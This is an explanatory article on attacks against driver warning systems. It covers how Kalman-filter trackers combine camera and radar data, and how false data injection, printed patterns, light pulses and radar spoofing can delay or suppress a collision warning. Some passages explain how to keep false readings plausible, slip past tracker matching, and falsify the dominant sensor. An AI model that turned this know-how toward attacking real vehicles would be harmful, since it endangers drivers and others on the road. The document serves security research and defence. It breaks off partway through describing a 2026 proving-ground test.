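# Security of driver assistance systems in which the car warns and the driver acts

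## How a warning system and a driver share the task of avoiding a crash

A driver assistance system supports a driver who stays responsible for driving. Some of these systems steer or brake, while others only warn. The most familiar warning-only system is forward collision warning (FCW), which alerts the driver to an impending crash with the vehicle ahead and leaves the braking to the driver. Because the driver relies on the warning to decide when to brake, someone who falsifies the readings behind it can cause a crash by influencing the driver's decisions, without controlling the brakes.

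A driver is looking at a phone while traveling on a straight road at 27 meters per second (about 60 mph). The car ahead is doing 17 meters per second (38 mph), so the gap shrinks by ten meters every second. The driver's car does not brake by itself, and the only protection is a warning light. The speeds come from a simulation that Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) used in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* to study attacks on forward collision warning (FCW). In the run without an attack, the light turns red, the driver takes 1.2 seconds to react, and braking starts with 14.6 meters left. Moderate braking uses up 12.8 of those meters before the two cars match speed, so the driver avoids a crash by less than two meters. If the light had turned red a fifth of a second later, the same driver braking in the same way would have hit the car ahead.

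From here on, the equipped car is the one with the warning system, and the lead car is the vehicle directly ahead of it.

### From the sensors to the brake pedal

Ma and colleagues divide FCW into five steps, following a publicly available design. In the first step, sensing, a forward-facing camera and radar take readings, 20 times a second in the simulated car. The second step, detection, identifies vehicles in the raw images and radar echoes and estimates their distance and speed. For the camera, an image-recognition network draws a box around each vehicle, and other software matches the boxes from one frame to the next and calculates the vehicle's distance and how fast that distance is changing. For the lead car, detection produces eight numbers per frame: its distance and velocity, along the road and across it, each measured by both the camera and the radar.

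Every reading contains some noise, so the eight numbers from a single frame are an unreliable basis for a warning. The system's tracker reduces the effect of this noise by following the lead car over time. Here it uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that repeatedly predicts a moving object's state and corrects the prediction with new readings. The tracker also performs sensor fusion, combining the camera's and the radar's readings into one estimate of the lead car's position, velocity and acceleration. On a busy road, the system must also identify which of several vehicles matters most. Ma and colleagues left out this problem by assuming a single vehicle ahead.

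The alert rule is the formula that turns the tracker's estimate into a warning or no warning. In this design it has three outcomes: green if the lead car is pulling away or holding its distance, yellow if the equipped car is closing in but still has room, and red if it is closing in and is already too near. Many production cars show the driver only the red warning.

Finally, the driver has to notice the warning, take it seriously and press the brake. Ma and colleagues use a very simple model in which the driver brakes 1.2 seconds after the red light comes on and releases the brake 1.2 seconds after it goes out.

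Eight measurements enter the tracker twenty times a second, but the driver sees only one colored light, or no light at all. The driver cannot see the measurements or the tracker's estimate, and so cannot check the light against them. Looking through the windshield gives the driver a view of the lead car that does not depend on the camera or the radar, but the warning matters most to a driver who is not looking.

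### Who brakes and who watches

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 0, 1 and 2, the driver remains responsible for watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The table below follows the definitions in *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Carmakers use PARTS to share data with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

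| Function | SAE level | What the car does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning (FCW) | 0 | Warns of a likely crash with the vehicle ahead | Watches the road, steers and brakes |
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | 0 | Warns, and brakes by itself when a crash is imminent | Watches the road, steers and brakes |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | Keeps a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead by accelerating and braking | Watches the road and steers |
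| Level 2 system | 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Supervises constantly and steps in when needed |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is classed as Level 0, even though the car brakes by itself, because the levels count only sustained control and an emergency stop is brief. The level is therefore a poor guide to security. Forward collision warning (FCW) is also Level 0, but a false sensor reading can trigger AEB's brakes directly, while with FCW it can affect the car only by influencing the driver.

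Level 2 systems reverse the usual roles, so the car works the controls and the driver keeps watch. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which the drivers failed to keep watch. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, and three people died. Neither car recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact. The investigators found that the San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's infotainment screen, and that the Philadelphia driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. They also judged that the cars' collision avoidance systems likely could not handle a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. Nobody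 had attacked either car, but in the final seconds these drivers were in much the same position as the driver in the opening case, except that they may not have had even a warning light to rely on.

### Warning and braking in the same car

Most vehicles with FCW used to lack automatic braking. According to PARTS, 12.8% of new US vehicles from the participating carmakers had FCW in model year 2015, and 4.0% had AEB. By model year 2023, both figures were 94.0%. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), which draws on the same carmakers' records, reports that every vehicle with AEB also had FCW, so subtracting the AEB count from the FCW count gives the number of warning-only vehicles. There were about a million in model year 2015, more than two thirds of all vehicles with FCW, and about 5,000 in model year 2023. The total over the nine years is roughly 2.6 million, out of 98 million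 vehicles.

Most new cars go beyond a pure warn-and-act system because they can also brake automatically. How far beyond depends on how much the automatic braking can do. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised US regulators and insurers that they would fit automatic emergency braking (AEB). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) helped broker the promise, and its *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes the minimum performance that counted. A system passes if it takes at least 10 mph off the car's speed in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or 5 mph off in both. In the opening case, where the closing speed is about 22 mph, a system that removed only 10 mph would still leave a collision at about 12 mph unless the driver braked too.

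Many current systems do far better than that, as IIHS points out, but they have limits. In NHTSA's preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles, AEB had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to the agency's November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Drivers can also turn some systems off. The NTSB lists drivers' ability to disable AEB among the deficiencies of Ford's design, and PARTS could not determine whether the systems in its crash data were switched on.

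Automatic emergency braking (AEB) may also fail when the warning does. Ma and colleagues describe Kalman filter tracking as the usual core of driver assistance systems, including forward collision warning (FCW) and AEB. If a car's warning and braking systems use the same tracker, one false estimate can disable both at once. It is hard to tell from published material how many production cars share a tracker between the two.

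### How common the systems are on new cars

Few new cars in the United States now lack FCW and AEB. NHTSA said in November 2026 that AEB was standard on almost all light-duty vehicles, and in December IIHS announced that the last of the 20 carmakers had met its promise for heavier pickups and vans. Carmakers did all of this voluntarily. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amends a federal standard that will require both FCW and AEB on every new light vehicle, with much harder tests than the voluntary ones. Carmakers have until 2029 to comply, and NHTSA has proposed extending the deadline to 2031.

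Level 2 systems are less widespread and vary more by country:

- In the United States, 33.8% of vehicles in the PARTS data had one in model year 2023. S&P Global (2025) expects more than 75% of new US sales to have one by 2032, and puts the worldwide share at 40% of sales in 2024.
- In Europe's five largest markets, 35% of new cars had one in 2025, up from 22% in 2022, according to JATO's *Self driving tech outpaces policy*. The United Kingdom led with 48%.
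- In China, an industry ministry official put the share at 70.5% of passenger cars for the first part of 2026, as Tang (2026), in *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%*, reported.

These sources count in different ways, so small differences between countries mean little. JATO puts just under 44% of new cars in Europe in the category with no automation, but that category corresponds to Level 0, which includes FCW and AEB, so these cars may still have such systems. EU law has required a set of assistance systems on all new cars since 2024.

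Among electric and plug-in hybrid cars sold in China from January to April 2026, 87.4% had Level 2 functions or better and 82.5% had automatic emergency braking (AEB), according to ChinaEVHome's *L2+ ADAS in 87.4% of China’s New Energy Passenger Cars in Jan-April* (2026), citing data from the China Passenger Car Association. If both percentages cover the same cars, at least 4.9% of them can steer and control their own speed but lack AEB.

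FCW and AEB are much less common in cars on the road than in new cars. *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (2026) cites a Highway Loss Data Institute estimate that a little over 28% of registered US vehicles had AEB in 2023. According to Automotive Fleet, the institute forecasts that FCW will reach 95% of registered vehicles in 2043 and AEB in 2045. Warning-only cars from the 2010s will therefore remain on the road for years.

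### What an attacker could change

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and of what counts as success. The attacks relevant here use false data injection, in which the attacker replaces true sensor readings with chosen false ones. The tracker and the alert rule then process the false readings as they were designed to process true ones.

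The result for the driver is a missed, delayed or false alert. A missed alert is a warning that never comes. A delayed alert comes too late, and in the opening case a delay of a fifth of a second was enough. A false alert is a warning when there is no danger, and a driver who brakes hard in response can be struck from behind by the next car.

An attacker usually also needs to avoid detection by both the car's automatic checks and the driver. A simple filter could throw out a reading that had the lead car gaining 10,000 meters per second within one second, an example from Ma and colleagues, so the attacker has to stay within what is physically plausible. The driver may notice a light that flickers or plainly contradicts the view ahead.

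A missed alert is harder for the driver to notice than a false one, because nothing appears or sounds. In a car that shows only red warnings, a dark dashboard can mean that the road is clear or that the system has stopped working properly. Engineers call a malfunction that the system does not report to the driver a silent failure. NHTSA has proposed procedures to verify that AEB systems can detect a malfunction and alert the driver, which should help with broken parts. But an attacker can inject false data without breaking any part, so the system's check for malfunctions may well find nothing wrong.

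In a 2021 paper at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, Ma and colleagues say theirs is the first study to examine the security of forward collision warning (FCW) as a hybrid human-machine system. They planned false camera readings in advance so that the warning light would be wrong at the critical moment. In their simulation, the modeled driver then braked late or needlessly, which led to a crash.

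Most research on these systems studies either the warning system or the driver, but not both. Engineers can run a tracker on recorded sensor data without a driver, and psychologists can put people in a driving simulator with warnings that work as designed. These tests are cheaper and safer than attacking a real car with a real driver in it, but testing the tracker and the driver separately may not be enough to judge whether a warning system is secure.

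## How the tracker combines camera and radar, and how a false reading spreads

A false camera reading can change the warning only through the tracker's estimate of the lead car's position. The tracker combines camera readings with radar readings and its own prediction, so only part of the camera's error enters the estimate. The Kalman filter's equations determine how large that part is and how long it lasts.

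### Prediction and correction

The filter describes the lead car with six numbers, which together make up its state. In the design that Ma and colleagues studied, the state in frame $t$ is, in slightly simpler notation:

$$x_t = (d_t, v_t, a_t, d'_t, v'_t, a'_t)$$

The first three numbers are the lead car's distance, velocity and acceleration along the road, relative to the equipped car. The three with a prime mark are the same quantities measured across the road. Frames are 0.05 seconds apart. The camera and radar supply distances and velocities but no accelerations, so the filter estimates acceleration from changes in the other readings.

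Two equations state what the filter assumes about the lead car's motion and about the sensors:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + \omega_t$$

$$y_t = C x_t + \psi_t$$

The matrix $A$ carries the state forward by one frame. In a typical model, it adds 0.05 times the velocity and a small acceleration term to the distance, and adds 0.05 times the acceleration to the velocity. The term $\omega_t$ covers whatever this motion model leaves out, such as the lead car's driver touching the brake. The list $y_t$ contains the eight camera and radar readings. The matrix $C$ picks out the part of the state that each reading measures, and $\psi_t$ is sensor noise.

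In this model, $\omega_t$ and $\psi_t$ are random, average to zero over time, and have covariance matrices $\Omega$ and $\Psi$. A covariance matrix lists the variance (average squared error) of each quantity and shows how errors in different quantities vary together.

In each frame, the filter first predicts the state from the previous estimate:

$$\hat{x}_t = A \bar{x}_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{\Sigma}_t = A \bar{\Sigma}_{t-1} A^\top + \Omega$$

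A hat marks a prediction, and a bar marks an estimate that the filter has corrected with readings. Their covariances are $\hat{\Sigma}_t$ and $\bar{\Sigma}_t$, respectively, and $\top$ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Adding $\Omega$ makes the prediction less certain than the estimate it came from.

The new readings then correct the prediction:

$$H_t = \hat{\Sigma}_t C^\top (C \hat{\Sigma}_t C^\top + \Psi)^{-1}$$

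$$\bar{x}_t = \hat{x}_t + H_t (y_t - C\hat{x}_t), \qquad \bar{\Sigma}_t = (I - H_t C)\hat{\Sigma}_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The difference $y_t - C\hat{x}_t$ is the gap between the readings and the prediction, and the gain $H_t$ sets how far that gap moves the estimate. The gain is larger when the prediction is less certain and the sensor is more precise.

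The formulas for the gain and the covariances do not include the readings themselves, so an engineer can compute both in advance, as Ma and colleagues point out. A standard Kalman filter therefore gives the camera the same weight whether it agrees with the radar or contradicts it.

### A camera reading that is 12 meters too long

This example uses only distance to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the lead car stays 40 meters away. The predicted distance and the camera's measurement each have a variance of 4, which means a typical error of two meters. The radar's measurement has a variance of 1, which means a typical error of one meter. These values are invented, and a real system's would differ.

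In one dimension, the Kalman filter's correction is a weighted average. Each source's weight is proportional to one divided by its variance, which gives 1/4 for the prediction, 1 for the radar and 1/4 for the camera. These add up to 1.5, so the final weights are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

Now the camera reads 52 meters, which is 12 meters too long, while the prediction and the radar are both correct:

$$\tfrac{1}{6}(40) + \tfrac{2}{3}(40) + \tfrac{1}{6}(52) = 42$$

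The estimate is two meters too long. In the next frame the prediction starts from this wrong estimate, so one sixth of the old error carries over and the camera adds another two meters. If the camera stays 12 meters too long and the weights stay fixed, the error grows from 2 meters to 2.33, then 2.39, and settles at 2.4. At that level, the amount that carries over and the amount that the camera adds come to exactly 2.4 meters again:

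$$e = \tfrac{1}{6}e + \tfrac{1}{6}(12), \qquad e = 2.4$$

Sensor fusion therefore reduces the error from the false reading to a fifth of its original size. More frames do not reduce it further because the error is always in the same direction, unlike random noise, where readings that are too long offset readings that are too short. The filter's calculated uncertainty still stays low. After each correction, the variance is about 0.67, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.8 meters, while the actual error is three times as large.

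In the opening case, the driver stopped closing in on the lead car with less than two meters to spare. If the tracker places the lead car 2.4 meters too far away, the real car is 2.4 meters closer when the light turns red, and the same driver would hit it.

The error depends heavily on which sensor gives the false reading. A radar reading 12 meters too long would produce an error of 8 meters in the first frame and 9.6 meters in the long run. Without radar, the camera and the prediction would each have half the weight, and the error from a camera reading 12 meters too long would climb toward the full 12 meters.

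### When the camera carries most of the weight

Newer systems often combine the sensors using neural networks, which learn from data how much weight to give each sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on recorded driving data. Each test corrupted either the camera images or the radar data, but not both.

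Corrupted images did far more harm than corrupted radar data. The strongest vertical motion blur cut the main accuracy score of both object-detecting models by about a quarter. In one of the distance-estimating models, the average error grew fivefold. Radar distances with a 200% error raised that model's average error by only 13%, and deleting 70% of the radar points raised it by less than 3%.

The comparison is rough because it is hard to say how much blur is equivalent to a given radar error. But the arithmetic above is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' explanation that the models draw mainly on the camera's dense images, while the radar supplies sparse points that the software filters and weights before using them. Although the radar dominates in the one-dimensional example and the camera dominates in these networks, in both cases an attacker gains most by falsifying the sensor with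 the greater weight.

How a false reading spreads also depends on when the system combines its sensors. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) distinguishes early, middle and late fusion. Early fusion merges raw data, and middle fusion merges features that software has extracted from the data. In both, a disturbance in one sensor can spread into the combined data before the system has checked that sensor separately. Late fusion keeps each sensor's conclusions separate for longer, which makes them easier to compare.

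The tracker in the warning study is close to late fusion, because camera and radar each produce their own distance and velocity before the filter averages them. A separate automatic test could compare the two sets of measurements before they are averaged, but the filter's equations do not include one.

### Why the error outlasts the false reading

The filter keeps no record of old readings, but each new prediction starts from the previous estimate, which those readings helped to produce. Let $\delta_t$ be the false amount that an attacker adds to the readings in frame $t$, and let $e_t$ be the resulting error in the estimate. The equations above then give

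$$e_t = (I - H_t C) A e_{t-1} + H_t \delta_t$$

The last term is the new error from the current frame. The other term is the old error, which $A$ carries forward and the correction reduces. When the false readings stop, $\delta_t$ drops to zero, but the old error fades over the following frames.

In the 12-meter example, the error fades quickly, from 2.4 meters to 0.4 in one frame and 0.07 in the next, because the prediction has a weight of only one sixth. A smoother filter takes longer. If the prediction's variance were 0.1 instead of 4, the camera's weight would fall to about 2%, and the first false reading would move the estimate by only 27 centimeters. The error would still reach 2.4 meters if the false readings continued, because the final level depends only on how the camera's variance compares with the radar's. Once the readings became true again, the error would take about six frames,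 or 0.3 seconds, to halve.

A smoother filter protects well against a single bad reading but much less well against a long run of them. This is why Ma and colleagues planned their manipulation over many frames.

An error in one quantity can also spread to another. In the opening case, the gap shrinks by ten meters every second. If the tracker's velocity estimate is wrong by ten meters per second in the other direction, the predicted gap does not shrink, and the predicted distance becomes half a meter too long in every frame until new readings correct it.

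The reverse can happen before the readings reach the filter. In the warning study, the camera's velocity reading is the change in distance between two frames multiplied by 20, so a distance error of one meter in a single frame creates a velocity error of 20 meters per second. If the software cannot match the car's image to one in the previous frame, it sets the velocity to zero, as if the gap were not changing.

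The acceleration estimate is especially vulnerable because the tracker has no sensor reading to check it against directly. In one of the simulations by Ma and colleagues, the lead car was pulling away at one meter per second. False camera velocities rose for several frames and then dropped sharply. The filter's acceleration estimate fell from 8.1 to −16 meters per second squared in a single frame and then stayed near −30, which is about three times the acceleration of gravity and far more than a road car can reach by braking. This false acceleration lowered the velocity estimate until the lead car appeared to be approaching at about ten meters per second, even though the radar readings were correct throughout.

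### Which reading belongs to which car

The tracker must decide which vehicle a reading belongs to before the filter can use it. The warning study did not need this step because there was only one vehicle ahead, but an attacker may be able to exploit it on a busy road.

*Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for camera-based trackers. The tracker runs a separate Kalman filter for each vehicle to predict where it will appear in the next image. It then scores how well each new detection fits each prediction. The score may be the overlap between the predicted and detected boxes, or the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between prediction and detection relative to the uncertainty in both. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the best overall set of pairs.

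This matching step already limits what an attacker can do. In the one-dimensional example, the gap between the prediction and the camera reading has an expected variance of 8, or a typical size of 2.8 meters. A gap of 12 meters is more than four times that. A tracker that rejects matches beyond three times the typical size would ignore the reading, so the attacker has to keep the false reading closer to the prediction.

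Detectors make mistakes, so trackers do not react to every missing or unexpected detection. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite recommended settings for a camera that records 30 frames per second. The tracker starts a new track only after the detector has found a vehicle in 6 frames, and deletes an old track only after 60 frames without a match. If an attacker makes the lead car vanish from the camera's detections for half a second, the tracker keeps predicting the car's position. To get the track deleted reliably, the attacker would have to hide the car from the detector for two seconds.

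The attack that Jia and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2020 exploits the same settings. For a few frames, an altered image makes the detector miss the car's true box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The false box is close enough to match the existing track, so the filter estimates a false sideways velocity. When the alteration stops, the detector finds the car in its true place again, but the track has drifted too far away to match it. The false track can then persist for up to two seconds, while the real car has no track for a fifth of a second.

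The team tested this on a computer using 20 clips of recorded driving, with camera data and no radar. Altering two to three frames was enough on average, and altering three succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Attacks that only tried to hide the car succeeded at most 25% of the time unless they lasted as long as the tracker's deletion limit.

A fifth of a second without a track matters to a warning system mainly if it falls just when the warning light should turn red. In a related criticism, Ma and colleagues argue that briefly disturbing the track cannot ensure that the software that depends on it will give the wrong alert.

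*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the one behind the warning study, reran the 2020 attack against the tracker in Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. The attack succeeded only 24.8% of the time with three detectors and 8.3% with a fourth. The paper's own version succeeded 98.1% of the time on average across four detectors and four trackers, and needed about three frames. It succeeded 97.5% of the time even against a tracker that adjusts its Kalman filter to the detector's confidence. The older attack may have looked weaker partly because the tracker was different, so neither its original 100% nor the later 24.8% shows how vulnerable trackers are in general.

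In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported driving-simulator tests of four trackers that use Kalman filters. They altered the camera images so that the detector reported many objects that were not there. Despite the filters, a combined score for detection and tracking fell from 53–56% to 15–17% with an older detector. With a newer detector, it fell to 25–27%.

The effect on a forward collision warning is less clear. In another of their tests, which used the same alteration on every image, most of the false objects were classified as birds or chairs, which a system that follows only vehicles would often discard. The score also covers all the objects in a scene, while a collision warning depends mainly on one of them.

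Researchers have since studied other parts of the tracking process. The title of *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes an attack that uses an object's path to confuse track identities. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) is about newer trackers that carry learned information from frame to frame.

### How camera and radar readings become false

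The warning study starts with false numbers already in the camera's data. In practice, an attacker could put them there by changing what is in front of the camera, interfering with the camera itself, or altering the data on its way to the tracker.

Changing the scene in front of the camera takes the least skill. Gupta and Passerone rate the ability needed to attack a camera as low because a printed pattern in its view can be enough. Such patterns can make a detector miss a vehicle, misplace it or report one that does not exist. Projected images and electronic screens can also create false objects. A warning system could then fail to alert the driver to a hidden or misplaced car, or give a false alert for a car that isn't there.

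But causing some error is much easier than causing a particular one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how errors move through a vehicle's software. They point out that an attacker prepares a printed pattern in advance, while the camera's view of it changes as both vehicles move. This makes it difficult to produce a precise error frame after frame. Tracking can partly offset this difficulty by turning an intermittent error into a continuous one. Whether the error then survives fusion depends on whether the attacked sensor dominates, as in the examples above.

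Light can also disturb a camera directly. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges several exposures of different lengths into one image to keep both bright and dark areas visible. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) spoiled the merged image with pulses of light that affected some exposures more than others. One smartphone produced almost black images in half the frames, compared with its images under steady light, while several other cameras produced brighter images. A camera without this kind of HDR also darkened in some frames, so strong flashing light in general may cause part of the effect.

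In the one-dimensional example, blinding the camera does less damage than making it report a believable but false distance, provided that the radar still works. If the image is so dark that the detector finds nothing, the tracker receives no camera reading. The radar's weight would then rise to four fifths and the prediction's to one fifth, and the estimate would stay correct.

Radar is harder to attack than the camera. Gupta and Passerone rate the ability needed as medium to high, although the attacker can work from a distance by radio. Jamming drowns out the real echoes with a strong signal. Spoofing imitates the echoes and can add an object or shift an existing one. Specially made materials can also produce false echoes without transmitting anything. According to Zhang and colleagues, the signal weakens with distance, hiding an object requires a powerful signal, and shifting an object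 requires a continuous series of false echoes.

An attacker with access to the vehicle's data could avoid these physical difficulties. Gupta and Passerone list the connections between components among the possible points of attack. Injecting false data there gives the most exact control, and the warning study assumes this kind of attack for the camera.

### What researchers have tested on real cars

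Some experiments have gone beyond simulation and recorded data. Ma, Wang and colleagues attached a printed pattern to the back of a standard sedan, filmed the car inside a parking structure and on the structure's roof, and ran the footage through Apollo. The attack separated the car from its track in 77.5% of cases on average, and succeeded more often in bright light (85%) than inside the structure (70%). When the team fed the resulting errors into a driving simulator, the simulated self-driving car crashed or stopped unnecessarily in 81.3% of runs. The test did not involve the sedan's own driver assistance system, and the team leaves open how well fusion with other sensors would protect against the attack.

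Domeke and colleagues tested a setup closer to a working driver assistance system. They installed a comma 3X, an aftermarket unit that runs the driver assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car and placed the light source three meters in front of its camera. In 23% of frames, the area of the image showing a traffic cone became much darker. Without the attack, the display showed a red, blocked path when an object was ahead, but during the attack it showed no path, red or green.

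These conditions favored an attacker. In the team's simulations, the effect fell sharply beyond about ten meters and was small in daylight. The light does not affect radar. The researchers say their test does not show a failure of object detection, sensor fusion or vehicle control.

Researchers have tested radar attacks on moving vehicles. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment with a Lincoln MKZ, a production model that researchers had equipped for autonomous driving. The experiment tested false radar signals in scenarios that included emergency braking and cruise control.

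For earlier work on commercial systems, *PaniCar* (2025) cites a 2019 study of false camera input to systems from Mobileye, a major supplier of driver assistance technology, and a 2020 investigation of driver assistance by the security company McAfee. The sedan and comma 3X experiments do not show how often a factory-fitted forward collision warning would come late or fail to appear.

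## When the car decides to warn, and how many seconds the driver has

An error of two meters in the tracker's estimate can cause a crash because the alert rule leaves the driver very little margin. Ma and colleagues took the rule from *Forward Collision Warning Using Sensor Fusion*, a worked example from MathWorks for MATLAB users. The rule uses the tracker's estimates of the distance $d$ to the lead car and the lead car's velocity $v$ relative to the equipped car. The velocity $v$ is negative when the gap is closing.

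- The light is green if $v \geq 0$.
- It is yellow if $v < 0$ and $d$ is greater than a safe distance $d^*$.
- It is red if $v < 0$ and $d$ is equal to $d^*$ or less.

The safe distance grows with the closing speed:

$$d^* = -1.2v + \frac{v^2}{0.8g}$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared.

### What the safe distance assumes about the driver

The term $-1.2v$ is the distance by which the gap shrinks in the 1.2 seconds that the rule allows the driver to start braking. The term $v^2/(0.8g)$ is the distance by which the gap shrinks while the driver brakes at 0.4g, until both cars travel at the same speed. It is the usual stopping distance, $v^2/(2a)$, with a deceleration $a$ of 0.4g.

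The formula has no safety margin, so the light turns red at the last moment when a driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds and brakes at 0.4g can still avoid contact.

Both numbers also appear in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the current test procedure of the European program that rates new cars for safety. In track tests of a warning, a robot presses the brake 1.2 seconds after the warning and slows the car at about 4 meters per second squared, or 0.4g. Euro NCAP (2019) specified the same settings, and MathWorks cites a Euro NCAP protocol as the source of its formula. The robot makes the test repeatable, but real drivers vary in how fast they react and how hard they brake.

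The rule also ignores acceleration, even though the tracker estimates it. If the lead car is braking, the gap closes faster than the formula assumes. *Context-Aware Target Classification with Hybrid Gaussian Process prediction for Cooperative Vehicle Safety* (2022) describes an alternative called CAMP Linear, which has the same two parts (distance closed during the delay, distance needed for braking) but adds a term for the difference in acceleration. With a 1.2-second delay and a lead car slowing at 4 meters per second squared, that term alone adds about 2.9 meters to the warning distance. CAMP Linear is clearly better for the driver in ordinary traffic, but it may be worse under attack if the acceleration comes from a tracker like the one in the warning study, where false camera velocities produced an absurd acceleration estimate.

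### The opening case without an attack

At a closing speed of 10 meters per second, the gap shrinks by 12 meters during the 1.2 seconds the driver takes to react and by another 12.76 meters during braking. The safe distance is therefore 24.8 meters, which leaves this driver no distance to spare.

In the simulated run, the warning came slightly early. The light turned red in frame 98, and the modeled driver braked 24 frames later with 14.57 meters left. The gap had shrunk by about 12 meters in the meantime, so it must have been about 26.6 meters when the light changed. Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference, but overestimating the closing speed by half a meter per second would be enough to produce it.

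The study does not report the rest of this example, which is calculated from its numbers. Braking used 12.76 of the 14.57 meters, leaving 1.81 meters. At 10 meters per second, the gap shrinks by that much in 0.18 seconds, so a warning three frames late would have left about 30 centimeters, and one four frames late would have led to a crash.

A slower driver has only the same 0.18 seconds to spare. Anyone who needs more than about 1.4 seconds to start braking hits the lead car, even with no attack and every component working as designed. Response times this long are common. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) cites medians of 1.38 seconds in daylight and 1.63 seconds at night.

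Harder braking gives the driver more time to react. At 0.8g, which most cars can manage on a dry road, the driver could take 2.0 seconds to react and still avoid the crash. At 0.3g the limit falls to just under one second. Even if the driver reacts too late to avoid the crash, the warning can reduce the speed of impact. A driver who takes 1.6 seconds and brakes at 0.4g hits the lead car at a relative speed of about 4 m/s (9 mph) instead of 10 m/s, and one who takes two seconds hits it at about 7 m/s (16 mph).

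The simulation restarts the modeled driver's 1.2-second reaction count whenever the light changes color, so a single yellow frame partway through the reaction would delay braking by more time than the driver had to spare. A real driver who had already looked up would probably keep moving toward the brake.

### Rules based on time to collision

Many warning systems use time instead of distance. Time to collision (TTC) is the distance to the lead car divided by the closing speed, which gives the number of seconds until impact if neither car changes speed. A simple system warns the driver when TTC falls to a fixed threshold. *A real-time warning system for rear-end collision based on random forest classifier* (2018) names TTC and time gap as the most popular criteria. Time gap is usually the distance divided by the following car's own speed, so it can detect a car that is following too closely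 at the same speed as the lead car. TTC misses this case because it is infinite when the speeds match, even if the cars are only two meters apart.

Dividing the safe distance by the closing speed puts the MathWorks rule in the same terms:

$$\text{TTC at the red light} = 1.2 + \frac{|v|}{0.8g}$$

The rule is therefore a TTC threshold that rises with the closing speed. The table compares it with a fixed threshold of 2.1 seconds. The last column shows how long the driver can take to react after the fixed warning and still avoid a crash by braking at 0.4g. All values are calculated.

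| Closing speed | Safe distance | TTC at the red light | Reaction time left by a fixed 2.1 s warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (11 mph) | 9.2 m | 1.8 s | 1.5 s |
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 24.8 m | 2.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | 46.7 m | 3.1 s | 0.2 s |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 75.0 m | 3.8 s | None |
| 27 m/s (60 mph) | 125.4 m | 4.6 s | None |

A fixed threshold gives the driver ample time at low closing speeds but warns much too late at high ones, unless the driver brakes very hard. The distance rule avoids this problem, but it can require a warning before the vehicle ahead is within radar range. In the last row, which corresponds to the opening case with a stationary vehicle ahead, the light should turn red at 125 meters, but the simulated radar could detect objects only up to 85 meters away. If the system first detected the vehicle at 85 meters, a driver with a 1.2-second reaction time would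 need to brake at about 0.7g.

Newer methods learn from data when to warn. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) reports that its system warned 2.8 seconds ahead on average, compared with 2.1 seconds for an improved TTC rule. It warned earlier at high speed (3.2 seconds above 80 km/h) than in slow city traffic (2.3 seconds below 40 km/h), much as the distance rule does.

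The paper also reports at least 1.8 seconds of warning in 95% of dangerous situations and considers this enough for safe braking, because it exceeds an average reaction time of 1.5 seconds. But with 1.8 seconds of warning, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has only 0.3 seconds left before impact. Braking at 0.4g from that point prevents a crash only if the closing speed is below about 2.4 meters per second (5 mph).

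### How early production cars warn

Carmakers have a reason to meet the 2.1-second threshold in the table. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*, from February 2025, describes a test in which cars earn points for warning the driver at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact. Warnings account for a third of the maximum score, and speed reductions by AEB account for the rest. An acceptable or good rating in this test is one of the requirements for the institute's top award in 2026. When IIHS tested small SUVs in 2024, the best-rated model warned more than 2.1 seconds before the projected impact in every trial.

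*Will it stop?* (Cellina, Donà and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed measurements. The team from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested two recent passenger cars on a Dutch proving ground in March 2026. The cars approached a stationary dummy vehicle 40 times with automatic emergency braking (AEB) and 56 times with adaptive cruise control. In 27 further runs, a vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed the dummy.

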